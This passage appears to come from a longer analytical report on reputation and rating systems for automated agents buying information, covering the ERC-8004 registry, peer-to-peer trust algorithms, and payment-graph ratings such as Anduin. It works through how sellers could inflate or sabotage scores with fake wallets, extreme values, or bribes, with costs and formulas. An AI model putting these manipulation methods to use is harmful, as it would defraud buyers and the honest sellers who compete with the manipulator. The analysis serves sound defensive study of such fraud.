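The remaining condition, that a few false ratings must not control the score, comes down to arithmetic. Suppose an agent has *n* honest ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to raise the average to a threshold *t*. If no rating can exceed *v*, the quickest way is to post *k* ratings of *v*. The new average is (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *k* gives

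*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*),

rounded up to a whole number. With 20 honest ratings averaging 80, a threshold of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 20 × 10/10, or 20. The seller then has forty ratings and an average of 90. On Base this costs about five cents, the price of one failure-rate report.

The launched registry makes manipulation even easier because it accepts scores of up to 10<sup>38</sup>. A single rating of *x* changes the average from *m* to (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1), so to reach an average of *t*, the manipulator needs *x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. In the example, that is 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290.

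A rival can use the same method to ruin an honest seller. One rating of −550 would bring the average of 80 down to 50. A long record offers little protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. If scores could not go below zero, the rival would need more ratings, but just seven zeros would bring the average of 80 down to just over 59.

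Absurd values are easy to discard, and QuickNode's explorer, a website for browsing the registry, excludes scores outside 0–100 when it calculates an agent's rating. So Xiong and colleagues also calculated how many ratings of 100 would lift real agents to 90, using only tags that seemed to follow a 0–100 scale. The median agent on each chain needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer. Real agents are easier to lift than the one in the example because they have so few ratings, on average 2 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

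Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out extreme values. The median is the middle rating when all are in order, so one rating of 290 has no more effect than one of 100. To control it, a manipulator has to supply about half the ratings. Suppose all twenty honest ratings are 80. Nineteen fake ratings of 100 leave the median at 80. The twentieth raises it to 90, halfway between the two middle ratings, and the twenty-first raises it to 100.

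| Target score | Ratings of 100 needed to lift the average | Ratings of 100 needed to lift the median |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 7 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 |
| 99 | 380 | 21 |

When scores have a maximum, the median is harder to raise slightly than the average but easier to raise close to the maximum. If some of the honest ratings are 90 or higher, raising the median to 90 takes fewer than twenty fake ratings. Even 380 ratings would cost only about a dollar on Base.

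Counting each wallet once would stop the crudest manipulation, such as the 1,181 ratings that one wallet on Base gave the same agent. But a seller who needs twenty-one ratings can open twenty-one wallets. Taking the median works as long as false ratings are in the minority, and Douceur argues that participants who know one another only as identities have no reliable way to ensure that.

### Who wrote the ratings

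Xiong and colleagues looked for manipulation in practice by tracing where the reviewers' money came from. A new wallet can't pay a network fee until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. For each reviewer, they found the first wallet that had sent this currency, followed the funding back to its origin, and grouped the reviewers who shared an origin, including across chains. They treated each group as a possible coordinated campaign and flagged its members.

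| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A buyer on Base that ignored the flagged reviewers would have no ratings left for almost nine in ten rated agents. On Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote fewer than half of the ratings, most rated agents would keep some. The reviewer percentage for BNB Smart Chain is based on only 76 wallets, but twenty of them, all with the same funder, wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70.

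Simpler counts, which don't depend on tracing money, also show that the ratings come from few independent raters. ASPERN, a data company that covers more blockchains, had counted 911,582 ratings by the start of December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, reports that agents seldom rate other agents and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets.

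### What a shared funder can prove

As with x402 payments, a shared funder can have an innocent explanation, such as a company funding all the wallets it holds for customers from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore did not treat shared funding as proof that one party controlled a group, and they kept exchanges from linking unrelated wallets. Xiong and colleagues left out wallets funded by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but they do not mention leaving out those funded by exchanges or wallet services. Their method could therefore group two strangers who withdrew their first funds from the same exchange.

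The 770 ratings on Base that cite a payment give some reason to worry about this. Flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody checks the payment field, so a reviewer can fill it with anything. Yet 669 of the ratings cite an x402 payment that appears on the ledger. Since only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged reviewers, at least 612 of those 669 came from flagged ones. All but one of the 669 payments went into an escrow account run by one platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol. The flagged reviewers may have paid to make their praise look genuine, or copied the details of other people's payments. They may also be ordinary customers who got their first funds from the same wallet service.

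Ling and colleagues relied on tracing where the money went after each payment. This test is of little use for ratings, because most reviewers on Base made no traceable x402-type payment.

Reviewers' behaviour can be more revealing than the source of their funds. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The wallets are very unlikely to have belonged to 80 satisfied customers, but the funding test would normally leave them out because the money came through a smart contract. The test can therefore miss obvious campaigns as well as flag innocent customers.

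Even where reviewers were coordinating, they may not have been promoting anyone. The strongest sign of promotion is on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a listed service. When these agents also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base the median barely changed. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated more than 11,000 agents with no description file, which a buyer would have little reason to choose. Much of this activity looks like software rating whatever it finds. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether any buyer lost money by trusting these scores.

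The 90.6% figure should not be read as the share of reviewers on Base who are frauds. There is much better evidence for a weaker claim, that most ratings on Base come from wallets with no visible purchase behind them and no clear sign of independence. That is reason enough for a buyer that knows nothing else about a seller to give the score very little weight.

### Whether anyone was meant to trust the average

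ERC-8004 warns that summaries of ratings are open to Sybil attacks unless the caller filters the reviewers, and its function for calculating an average requires a list of reviewers to include. The caller can also limit the average to a single tag. ERC-8004 never proposed that buyers rely on a raw average, and it expects other services to do more sophisticated scoring and to assess the reviewers too. CryptoSlate describes the registry as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can compute their own measures of trust.

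Xiong and colleagues acknowledge these defences but say that the expected services for assessing reviewers do not yet exist. Choosing a single tag helps little when reviewers score it on different scales. Any outside scoring service would also have to start from the same ratings, which cost little to post and few of which cite a purchase. Some projects, including Helixa for agents on Base, have begun to calculate their own scores, but only buyers who use those projects benefit.

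The designers have a point, since the failure of a raw average shows only what would happen to a careless buyer. But requiring a list of reviewers does not make a buyer careful. The registry supplies the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, and a developer in a hurry can get the unfiltered average by passing back the whole list. A more careful developer has to work out which addresses belong to independent customers, and the registry does not contain that information.

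Xiong and colleagues suggest that the registry could require each rating to refer to a verified payment, and could limit the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. Both measures would make manipulation more expensive, but a seller could pay itself from a second wallet and get most of the money back. It could also fund its wallets through several exchanges to hide the connection between them. The limit on shared funders might also force the genuine customers of a wallet service to share the influence of a single reviewer.

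Zhang and colleagues add that a public score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose. If an agent will pay more to higher-rated sellers, a seller can spend a few cents on its rating and then charge much more. Filtering reviewers can reduce this risk for a buyer that already trusts some of them, such as companies it has dealt with before. The manufacturer's agent faces forty wallets it has never seen and has no reviewers it already trusts.

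## What peer-to-peer networks taught about trusting strangers

In the early 2000s, millions of people used peer-to-peer networks to fetch files from the computers of other users (their *peers*). Like the manufacturer's agent, they knew nothing about the strangers who supplied what they wanted. Researchers tried several ways of deciding whom to trust. Most of them depended on somebody noticing that a file was fake, which is easy for a song but hard for a figure such as a failure rate.

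### Decoys among the songs

Kazaa was then the most popular of these networks, with more than three million active users on a typical day. Record companies paid firms such as Overpeer to flood it with damaged copies of new songs, hoping frustrated users would give up. Researchers call this *pollution*. Most polluters damaged the recording, often by putting tens of seconds of noise in the middle. Others changed only the label, so that an old song carried the title of a new hit.

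*Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) measured how far pollution had spread on Kazaa, a file-sharing network. Kazaa relied on 20,000 to 30,000 of its users' better-connected computers to index what their neighbours were sharing. The researchers worked out enough of Kazaa's secret protocol to query nearly all of these computers within an hour, and on 1 May 2004 they searched for seven recent songs. They found between 174,106 and 1.8 million copies of each song, in 8,000 to 49,447 versions, since any change to the file or its label made a new version.

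There were too many versions to listen to, so the researchers sorted them with software. It marked a version as polluted if the file would not decode into sound, or if its length differed by more than 10% from the track on the CD. For two songs, the researchers then listened to all 651 versions that had passed this test and found 50 decoys, so the published pollution figures are slightly too low.

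Of the 500 most common versions of Beyoncé's "Naughty Girl", 62% were decoys, and these made up 73% of the copies. Older hits were mostly clean, with under 2% of copies polluted for three of the five songs tested. Accidents would have affected old and new songs alike, so most of the pollution must have been deliberate, and the polluters concentrated on the songs that earned the most. A dishonest seller of information has the same reason to falsify selectively, so an inspector who bought a random sample of five-cent reports might find nearly all of them accurate and learn little about the few that could influence a large order.

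Kazaa let users rate the files they shared, but only 0.8% to 1.8% of the copies had a rating. Liang and colleagues concluded that polluters were rating their own decoys and that the system was meaningless under attack. Their figures suggest the ratings were slightly more useful than that. Only 2% of the well-rated copies of Britney Spears's "Toxic" were decoys, compared with 52% of all copies. But good ratings were less reliable for the two most polluted songs, where about half of the well-rated copies were decoys.

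Popularity was also an unreliable guide. Princeton CITP's *Can P2P Nets Be Poisoned?* describes a study of networks that listed the files with the most copies first. This ranking worked for songs that nobody was attacking, but simulations showed that a polluter could exploit it by releasing many copies of one decoy at once. An agent that buys three reports and believes the figure that two of them share takes a similar risk, because one seller may have written both.

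Decoys also spread because people left them in their shared folders, where others downloaded them. In *Understanding Pollution Dynamics in P2P File Sharing*, Lee, Choi and colleagues studied how people handled downloads and identified awareness of pollution as one of the main factors to model. Someone who plays a decoy song hears the noise and can delete the file, but an agent that reads a false failure rate gets no such warning and may repeat the figure in a recommendation that other agents read.

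### What a hash can check

A *hash* is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string. BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, cuts each file into pieces and lists their hashes in a small description file called a torrent. The downloader's software computes the hash of each piece as it arrives and discards any piece whose hash does not match the one listed. This prevents a stranger from inserting noise into a song while sending it.

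A torrent's hashes only show that the downloaded file is the one the torrent describes. If someone makes a torrent from a decoy labelled as a hit song, every piece of the decoy will match. *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (Walsh and Sirer, 2006) attributes BitTorrent's relative cleanliness partly to the people who moderated its lists of torrents, and warns that automatically generated lists were beginning to let pollution in.

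Kazaa users posted the hashes of good files on message boards. Liang and colleagues doubted that this would work. Two people who copied the same song from the same CD could easily produce files with different hashes, so a list of good hashes would never be complete. Somebody would also have to maintain the list and defend it against lawsuits.

Hashes are still useful for bought information. If a seller publishes a report's hash before the sale, the buyer can check that it received that report and not one written specially for that buyer. However, no moderator can post the hash of the *true* failure-rate report, because the failure rate is what the buyer is trying to find out, and the seller may not write the report until it has seen the question.

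### Weighting opinions by who holds them

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposes rating peers instead of files, because a malicious peer can produce any number of decoy files. It assumes that peers who supply good files probably also give honest opinions of other peers.

Each peer *i* starts with its own experience of each other peer *j*. It subtracts the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones to get *s*<sub>ij</sub>. It then replaces any negative result with zero and divides by the total:

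*c*<sub>ij</sub> = max(*s*<sub>ij</sub>, 0) / Σ<sub>j</sub> max(*s*<sub>ij</sub>, 0)

The resulting *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Each peer's shares add up to 1, so a dishonest peer cannot gain influence by declaring enormous trust in a friend, the way a single wallet can on ERC-8004 by submitting a huge score.

To judge a peer *k* that it has never met, *i* can ask the peers it knows and weight their answers by how much it trusts them, which gives Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>ij</sub>*c*<sub>jk</sub>. It can then ask their acquaintances, and so on. EigenTrust does this for the whole network at once by repeating one calculation until the scores settle:

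*t*′ = (1 − *a*)*C*<sup>T</sup>*t* + *a* *p*

Here *t* is the list of every peer's current score, and *t*′ is the list after the next round. *C* is the table of the shares *c*<sub>ij</sub>, and multiplying *t* by *C*<sup>T</sup> (the table with its rows and columns exchanged) passes each peer's score on to the peers it trusts. The list *p* divides one unit of trust among a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's founders, and *a* is the fraction of all trust that returns to them in every round. A peer that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

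Suppose there are four peers and *a* is 0.2. A is pre-trusted and trusts only B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to M1, which once sent it a good file. M1 and its accomplice M2 trust only each other. When the scores settle, B's score must be 0.8 times A's, because only A trusts B. A's score must be 0.2 plus 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) times B's. These equations give A about 47% of all trust and B about 38%, which leaves about 15% for M1 and M2.

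If *a* were zero, the pair would eventually end up with all the trust, because a tenth of the trust that reaches B would go to M1 and never come back. If A held all the trust at the start, A and B together would have less than a tenth of it after 44 rounds.

Inventing the fake identity M2 more than doubles M1's share of all trust, from 3.4% to 8.4%, because without M2, M1's own share would go back to A. Adding a thousand more fakes would not increase the total held by M1 and its accomplices, since all of their trust has to come in through B. They would gain much more by earning more of B's trust. If B gave M1 20% instead of 10%, M1 and M2 would together hold 26% of all trust.

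Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks, most with about a hundred peers or fewer. Peers chose whom to download from at random, with better odds for those with higher scores, and sent 10% of their requests to peers with a score of zero to give newcomers a chance. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

| What the malicious peers did | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|
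| Sent only fakes and vouched for one another (40% of all peers) | About 10% of downloads were fake, compared with 87% without ratings |
| Sent real files half of the time | 28% of downloads were fake |
| Divided the work: some sent only real files and vouched for partners that sent only fakes | 500 real uploads bought about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each peer mixed real and fake files |
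| Sent one fake, then returned under a new name | Not simulated; new names could dominate the requests set aside for newcomers |
| Sent one virus in every hundred files | Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not address this |

The first result is impressive, because honest mistakes account for about half of the remaining fakes. But the simulated peers recognised every fake after downloading it, and EigenTrust has no other source of information about quality. If the manufacturer's agent believes a false failure rate, it will count the purchase as satisfactory and pass some of its trust to the liar.

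Pre-trusted peers would also be hard to find in an open market of agents, because it has no founders whom everyone accepts. Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of these peers must belong to a malicious group, but they leave how to choose them to later research. A buyer could nominate companies it already knows, but the resulting scores would be specific to that buyer.

### Rating the file instead of the peer

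Walsh and Sirer went back to rating files. Their system, Credence, was an addition to LimeWire, a program for the Gnutella network. They released it in March 2005 and followed its users for nine months. A user could mark a file as authentic or misleading. Before another user downloaded the file, Credence collected the votes on it and weighted each vote by how well the voter's past votes matched the downloader's.

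The weight is a standard correlation. Take the files on which two users have both voted, and let *a* and *b* be the fractions that each user approved and *p* the fraction that both approved. The weight is then

*θ* = (*p* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose two users voted on the same ten files, each approved five, and four of their approvals matched. Then *θ* is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.6. Someone who voted at random would get a weight near zero, so their votes would count for almost nothing. Someone who always voted the opposite way would get −1, and Credence would reverse their votes, so a peer that lied every time would be as useful as an honest one. If two users had not voted on any of the same files, Credence looked for a chain of users linking them and multiplied the weights along it.

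Credence ignored what people shared and counted only explicit votes. The data supported this choice, since 72% of the 123 users who had both voted on a file and shared it were sharing at least one file they had voted against. Having a file was not an endorsement of it. Buying a report isn't an endorsement either, but public indexes of x402 services rank sellers by completed payments.

The researchers collected 39,761 votes on 35,690 files, of which 33,530 had only one vote. Credence still identified 75% of the decoys that came up in test searches, because the large attacks reused the same few decoys. It caught every decoy that three or more peers were offering. Among rarer decoys, it caught nearly twice as many as it missed, and the ones it missed had no votes.

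A report written for one buyer would have no votes from earlier buyers. Even if many agents buy a report, their votes might mislead. Walsh and Sirer asked users only whether a file matched its description, because they expected nearly all honest people to agree about decoys. Buyers of a report that gives a false failure rate for a part might also agree, and all be wrong. If nine agents accept the figure and a tenth tests the parts and disputes it, the other nine will give the tenth's votes less weight because it disagreed with them.

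Credence would work better for facts that come out later, such as the next day's price of a metal, because an agent could base its votes on what happened. The agent would still need to build its own voting record first. Most Credence users who found a like-minded voter had cast several votes before they did, and 70% of them needed up to 17.

### Why one public score cannot keep out fakes

EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted peers, and Credence starts from the user's own votes. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a rating system needs a starting point like these to resist fake identities.

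Cheng and Friedman treated a network as a graph, in which each identity is a point and each arrow shows how much one identity trusts another. A *reputation function* uses the graph to give every identity a score. The function is *symmetric* if the scores don't depend on the identities' names, so two identities that swap places in the graph also swap scores. PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, is symmetric. They showed that no symmetric function is Sybilproof, leaving aside functions that give every identity the same score.

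In the proof, a seller, M, ranks below the best seller, T. M creates a fake identity for every member of the network and copies all the arrows between them. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function has to give the fake T the same score as the real T. M owns the fake T and is therefore tied for first place, without persuading any honest member to trust it. According to lecture notes by Loiseau (2016), *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

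A function that starts from one identity can avoid this. One method treats trust as water and each arrow as a pipe with a fixed capacity. A seller's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from the buyer. If A is the buyer in the earlier example, at most 0.1 can reach M1, because that is the capacity of the pipe from B. Adding fakes behind M1 doesn't change that limit.

Loiseau notes that this *max-flow* method stops a seller from using fakes to raise its own score, but not from improving its rank. If a rival's trust flows through M1, M1 can cut it off and move up the list. Another method, PathRank, prevents both. Having a starting point for trust is not enough to prevent manipulation, since EigenTrust has pre-trusted peers and inventing M2 still raised M1's score.

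This result applies fully to bought information because it concerns identities, whatever they sell. If a registry ranks sellers using only the pattern of ratings between unknown wallets, and counts every wallet alike, no formula can stop sellers from using fake wallets to raise their rank. Each buyer needs a starting point for trust that the seller cannot copy, and a new buyer may not have one. Limiting the influence of fake wallets also does not stop a real customer who believed a false report from sincerely recommending its seller.

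### What free new names cost everyone else

A cheat who cannot repair a bad reputation can abandon it by taking a new pseudonym. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects honest newcomers.

In their model, the members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. In every round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the members. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

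If people have to keep their names, the community can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If new names are free, a member can cheat and return as a newcomer under another name, and a community that welcomes newcomers would be rewarding its cheats. Established members can discourage this by cheating newcomers some of the time, which newcomers put up with until they have a record worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues.

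The dues are partly wasted, because when an established member cheats a cooperative newcomer, the member gains 1 more than by cooperating, but the newcomer ends up 2 worse off. In a large community, the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*). If a tenth of the members leave each round (*α* = 0.1), that is about 0.95, a loss of about half a unit over an average stay of ten rounds. Friedman and Resnick prove that if members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. So when names are free, distrust of newcomers causes a loss that a community can't avoid by being more generous.

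A newcomer's dues can take different forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and people who traded game cards online expected the newcomer to send a card first. In an ordinary x402 purchase, the buyer pays before reading the report, even if the seller's wallet is brand new, so a new seller doesn't take the risk of going first. Its dues are instead low prices and lost sales, which hurt an honest seller that has paid for tests more than one that makes up its numbers.

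Charging an entry fee for each new name would avoid the mistreatment of newcomers, but the fee is hard to set. Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to stop wealthy cheats can keep out poorer honest members. This problem is extreme in the market for paid services. A $10 fee would have exceeded the total income of most of the sellers that Ling and colleagues found on Base, while a supplier competing for a $100,000 order would hardly notice it.

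Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that a person can get only once in a lifetime for each community. An intermediary checks who is applying, then signs the new identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members know that the holder can't get a second identifier, but nobody knows who the holder is. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, makes a similar case for online discussion, combining proof that an account belongs to a real person with standing that the holder can't transfer. But sellers of information are often companies, and somebody who can register a new company can probably get a new identifier too.

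The argument about easily replaced names applies to bought information whenever buyers discover that a seller lied. Friedman and Resnick assume an accurate public record of who cheated, and they leave aside whether members' reports of cheating can be trusted. A seller whose false information goes unnoticed has no bad record to escape, so it can keep the same name for years.

### Behaving well until it pays to cheat

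Members in Friedman and Resnick's model do not know when they will leave. If they did, they would have no reason to behave well in their last round. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis on one possible remedy, which is to let people sell their names when they leave. A clean record then keeps its value to the end, although a cheat could buy it.

A seller of information may gain more from one lie than its reputation is worth, even if it plans to stay in the market. Let *G* be what it gains from the lie, *d* the chance that somebody notices the lie and traces it to the seller, and *L* what the seller then loses. The seller profits from lying when *G* is greater than *dL*. Since the seller can start again under a new name, *L* is no more than the cost of building an equally good reputation under that name.

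Suppose the failure-rate service makes a profit of two cents on each report and sells a thousand a month, or $240 a year. If supplier B offers $1,000 for a false report to help it win the manufacturer's order, the service gains by accepting even if it is certain to lose a year's business. If only one lie in a hundred is detected, a bribe of $2.40 is enough to break even. A long record of honest five-cent sales is therefore weak evidence of how a seller will behave when much more depends on the answer.

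The file-sharing systems had trouble with this strategy even though their users could recognise a fake. A peer might serve a hundred customers and send a virus to one of them. EigenTrust counts the victim's experience as −1, then replaces it with zero, the same value as for a peer the victim has never met. The complaint therefore has no effect, and the other 99 customers continue to trust the peer. The strongest attack that Walsh and Sirer examined on Credence was also of this kind. The attacker votes honestly on many files that it doesn't care about, then lies about a few that it does. Some users' software would keep counting the attacker's votes, because the honest ones had helped those users more than the lies had hurt them.

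Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems are safe only because their designers keep the methods secret, avoid high stakes or have other information about who is malicious. Christiano's example is people who do one another favours but can barely tell when somebody has done one, much like an agent buying failure rates. Under the protocol Christiano proposes, an honest user's worst possible loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings, so the average loss per dealing shrinks over time. But a manufacturer that places one very large order may not have enough dealings for the average to help.

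Such a buyer can at least avoid revealing which purchase matters. It could ask for the failure rates of forty suppliers instead of three, or buy a standard report that the service also sells to others. If supplier B has bribed the service, the figure for B will still be false, but the service would have to tell the same lie to every customer, including any who have tested B's parts themselves.

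## Ratings built from a buyer's own payment history

The manufacturer's agent may never have bought a failure-rate report, but it has probably paid for something else. Suppose it has spent $4 with a customs-data service. Some of the other agents that use that service may also have paid the seller of failure-rate reports. Their purchases are better evidence than forty ratings from unknown wallets, because the seller can't make its own wallets customers of the customs service without paying it.

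Cheng and Friedman showed that a score must be calculated from a particular starting point to prevent fake identities from raising it. A buyer's past payments provide such a starting point, and nobody else can forge them because only the buyer can sign payments from its own wallet.

### How a narrow link limits a fraud

In these max-flow systems, each pipe is a past dealing between two parties, and its capacity is the money that changed hands. A *cut* is any set of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the seller. All the flow must pass through every cut, so it can't exceed the total capacity of any cut. A standard theorem proves that the maximum flow equals the smallest of these totals. Someone defending a market therefore needs to find only one low-capacity cut that an attacker can't enlarge cheaply.

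Post, Shah and Mislove applied this to online auctions in *Bazaar* (2011), which is unrelated to the Information Bazaar described earlier. On eBay they had found a seller who made more from two fraudulent sales of expensive goods than from hundreds of honest ones. Another seller built up a good record, then took payment for many items at once, before complaints arrived, and delivered none of them.

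In Bazaar, the marketplace's operator links two accounts whenever they complete a successful sale, and the link's capacity is the total value of their sales. Before a new sale, the operator calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller and flags the sale if the flow is less than the price. While the buyer waits for the goods, the operator subtracts the price from the links along the route between them, so the seller cannot use the same capacity to take a second buyer's money. If the buyer leaves a bad review, the subtraction becomes permanent. Otherwise the operator restores the capacity, and after a good review it also adds a new link with capacity equal to the price.

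Suppose a fraudster has five accounts and records huge fictitious sales between them. One of the accounts has made a genuine $5 sale to an honest user. Every route from an honest buyer to any of the five accounts runs through that $5 link, so the accounts together can steal at most $5 before the link is gone. In general, a group of cheats can steal no more than the value of its past honest trade with everyone else, provided that the victims complain.

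Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 8.9 million items of feedback from eBay's British site, covering five categories over 90 days. Among users with at least five transactions, Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. They estimated that it would have flagged £164,792 worth of auctions that ended in negative feedback, about 36% of the total, though some of those buyers may have been disappointed rather than defrauded.

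Bazaar gives a yes-or-no result for one proposed sale. An agent choosing among hundreds of information services needs a ranking, and at five cents a report, a great many of those services would pass Bazaar's check.

### Three steps to an unfamiliar seller

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, the company that issues USDC, adapted the method to rank sellers on x402 (*Anduin*, 2026). Their system, also called Anduin, uses only payments already on public ledgers, so nobody has to write reviews, leave a deposit or change the way they pay.

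Anduin puts buyers on one side of a graph and sellers on the other. A wallet that both buys and sells appears on both sides. Each link represents what one buyer has paid one seller over a recent period, usually 90 days. To rate a seller that the manufacturer's agent has never tried, Anduin looks for routes with three steps:

1. from the agent to a seller it has paid, such as the customs-data service;
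2. from that service to another of its customers;
3. from that customer to the unfamiliar seller.

A seller with no such route gets no rating. The restriction forces an attacker to do business with sellers the agent already uses.

Ramji and colleagues illustrate their three ratings with an example that fits the manufacturer's case. The agent has paid the customs service $4. Two of the service's other customers, F and G, have also paid the failure-rate seller. F has paid $8 to each seller, and G has paid $1 to each.

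| Rating | How it treats the agent's $4 | Score of the failure-rate seller |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | F and G share it | 4 |
| Sum | F and G each get a separate copy | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified | F and G draw on a common pool of two copies | 8 |

The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow, which cannot exceed 4 because only $4 can leave the agent. Any seller with enough customers reaches that limit, so sellers often tie. In tests, the flow rating produced ties for 78% of buyers.

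The sum rating avoids most ties by giving each fellow customer its own copy of the agent's capacity. Let *w*<sub>xy</sub> be what *x* has paid *y*. For agent *a* and unfamiliar seller *s*, the rating is

Σ<sub>c</sub> min(*B*<sub>c</sub>, *w*<sub>cs</sub>), where *B*<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> min(*w*<sub>ak</sub>, *w*<sub>ck</sub>).

Here *c* runs over the fellow customers and *k* over the sellers the agent already knows. F can contribute only 4 of its 8, because the agent itself paid only $4, and G contributes 1.

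The amplified rating lets F use the capacity that G leaves unused. Two copies of the agent's $4 supply $8. F and G could carry $9 between them, so the full $8 gets through and the score is 8. The amplified rating gives more weight to the new seller's heavy customers, whose influence the sum rating may limit.

### Why fake customers must spend real money

Suppose the failure-rate seller is hostile and F and G do not exist. The seller can open any number of wallets and pay itself from them, which costs only network fees because the money comes back. But to create a route, each wallet must also pay a seller the agent knows. The total of those outside payments is *m*.

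Every route from the agent to the hostile seller passes through one of the outside payments, so these payments form a cut with capacity *m*, and the flow rating cannot exceed *m*. The amplified rating enlarges only the links that leave the agent, and the cut lies one step beyond them, so *m* limits that rating too. Under the sum rating, each fake customer contributes at most what it paid to the agent's known sellers, and these contributions total at most *m*. A score of 100 therefore costs the seller at least $100, however many wallets it opens.

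The agent's own payments also form a cut, so no seller's flow rating can exceed the agent's total past spending, however much an attacker spends.

Extra identities still help the attacker under the other two ratings. Paying the customs service $10 from one wallet raises the hostile seller's score only to 4, but splitting the $10 across three wallets, as $4, $4 and $2, raises it to 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits the score to the amount spent.

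Simpler ways of using the same records are much easier to manipulate. *Collaborative filtering*, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", counts how many fellow customers have paid the new seller. A fake customer needs only two tiny payments to be counted, one to the customs service and one to its owner. If a rating instead adds up fellow customers' spending with the new seller, one fake customer is enough, because it can pay its owner any amount and get the money back.

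### What the test measured

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, that 162,882 buyers made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They calculated ratings from payments in the 90 days up to 21 June and tested them against buyers' payments over the next 30 days. A rating succeeded if its top-ranked seller was the next new seller the buyer paid.

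Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Only 813 of those could be included, because the rest didn't move to a new seller that already had at least two buyers. The 813 buyers had an average of 381 sellers to choose from, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

To estimate the cost of an attack, the researchers added a hostile seller to the records and calculated the least it would have to spend to top every test buyer's list. They assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

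| Rating | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |

The amplified rating predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to capture. Their accuracy differs by 0.4 points, or roughly three buyers. Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% for the amplified rating, but that figure comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each total, and they calculated the attack costs for the version in the table. First place in a ranking by total payments looks extremely secure only because one seller had received millions of payments. An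 attacker could still reach the top 25, where an agent might look next, for $310.

The $8,259 is the cost of deceiving every buyer. Capturing only the biggest spender costs $291 under the amplified rating, even though that buyer had spent $12,612 in the 90 days. The same attack would cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering, so Anduin is a large improvement, but $291 is small compared with a hundred-thousand-dollar order. Smaller spenders are even less protected. Extending the attack from the top 79 spenders to all 813 adds $2,769, or less than $4 for each extra buyer.

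The cost of an attack depends on the small payments that the agent and its fellow customers have already made, while the attacker's reward depends on the decision the agent is about to make. Ramji and colleagues treat every payment to an honest seller as money lost, but the attacker receives data that it may be able to use or sell, so it may recover part of the cost.

### Sellers that have earned real customers

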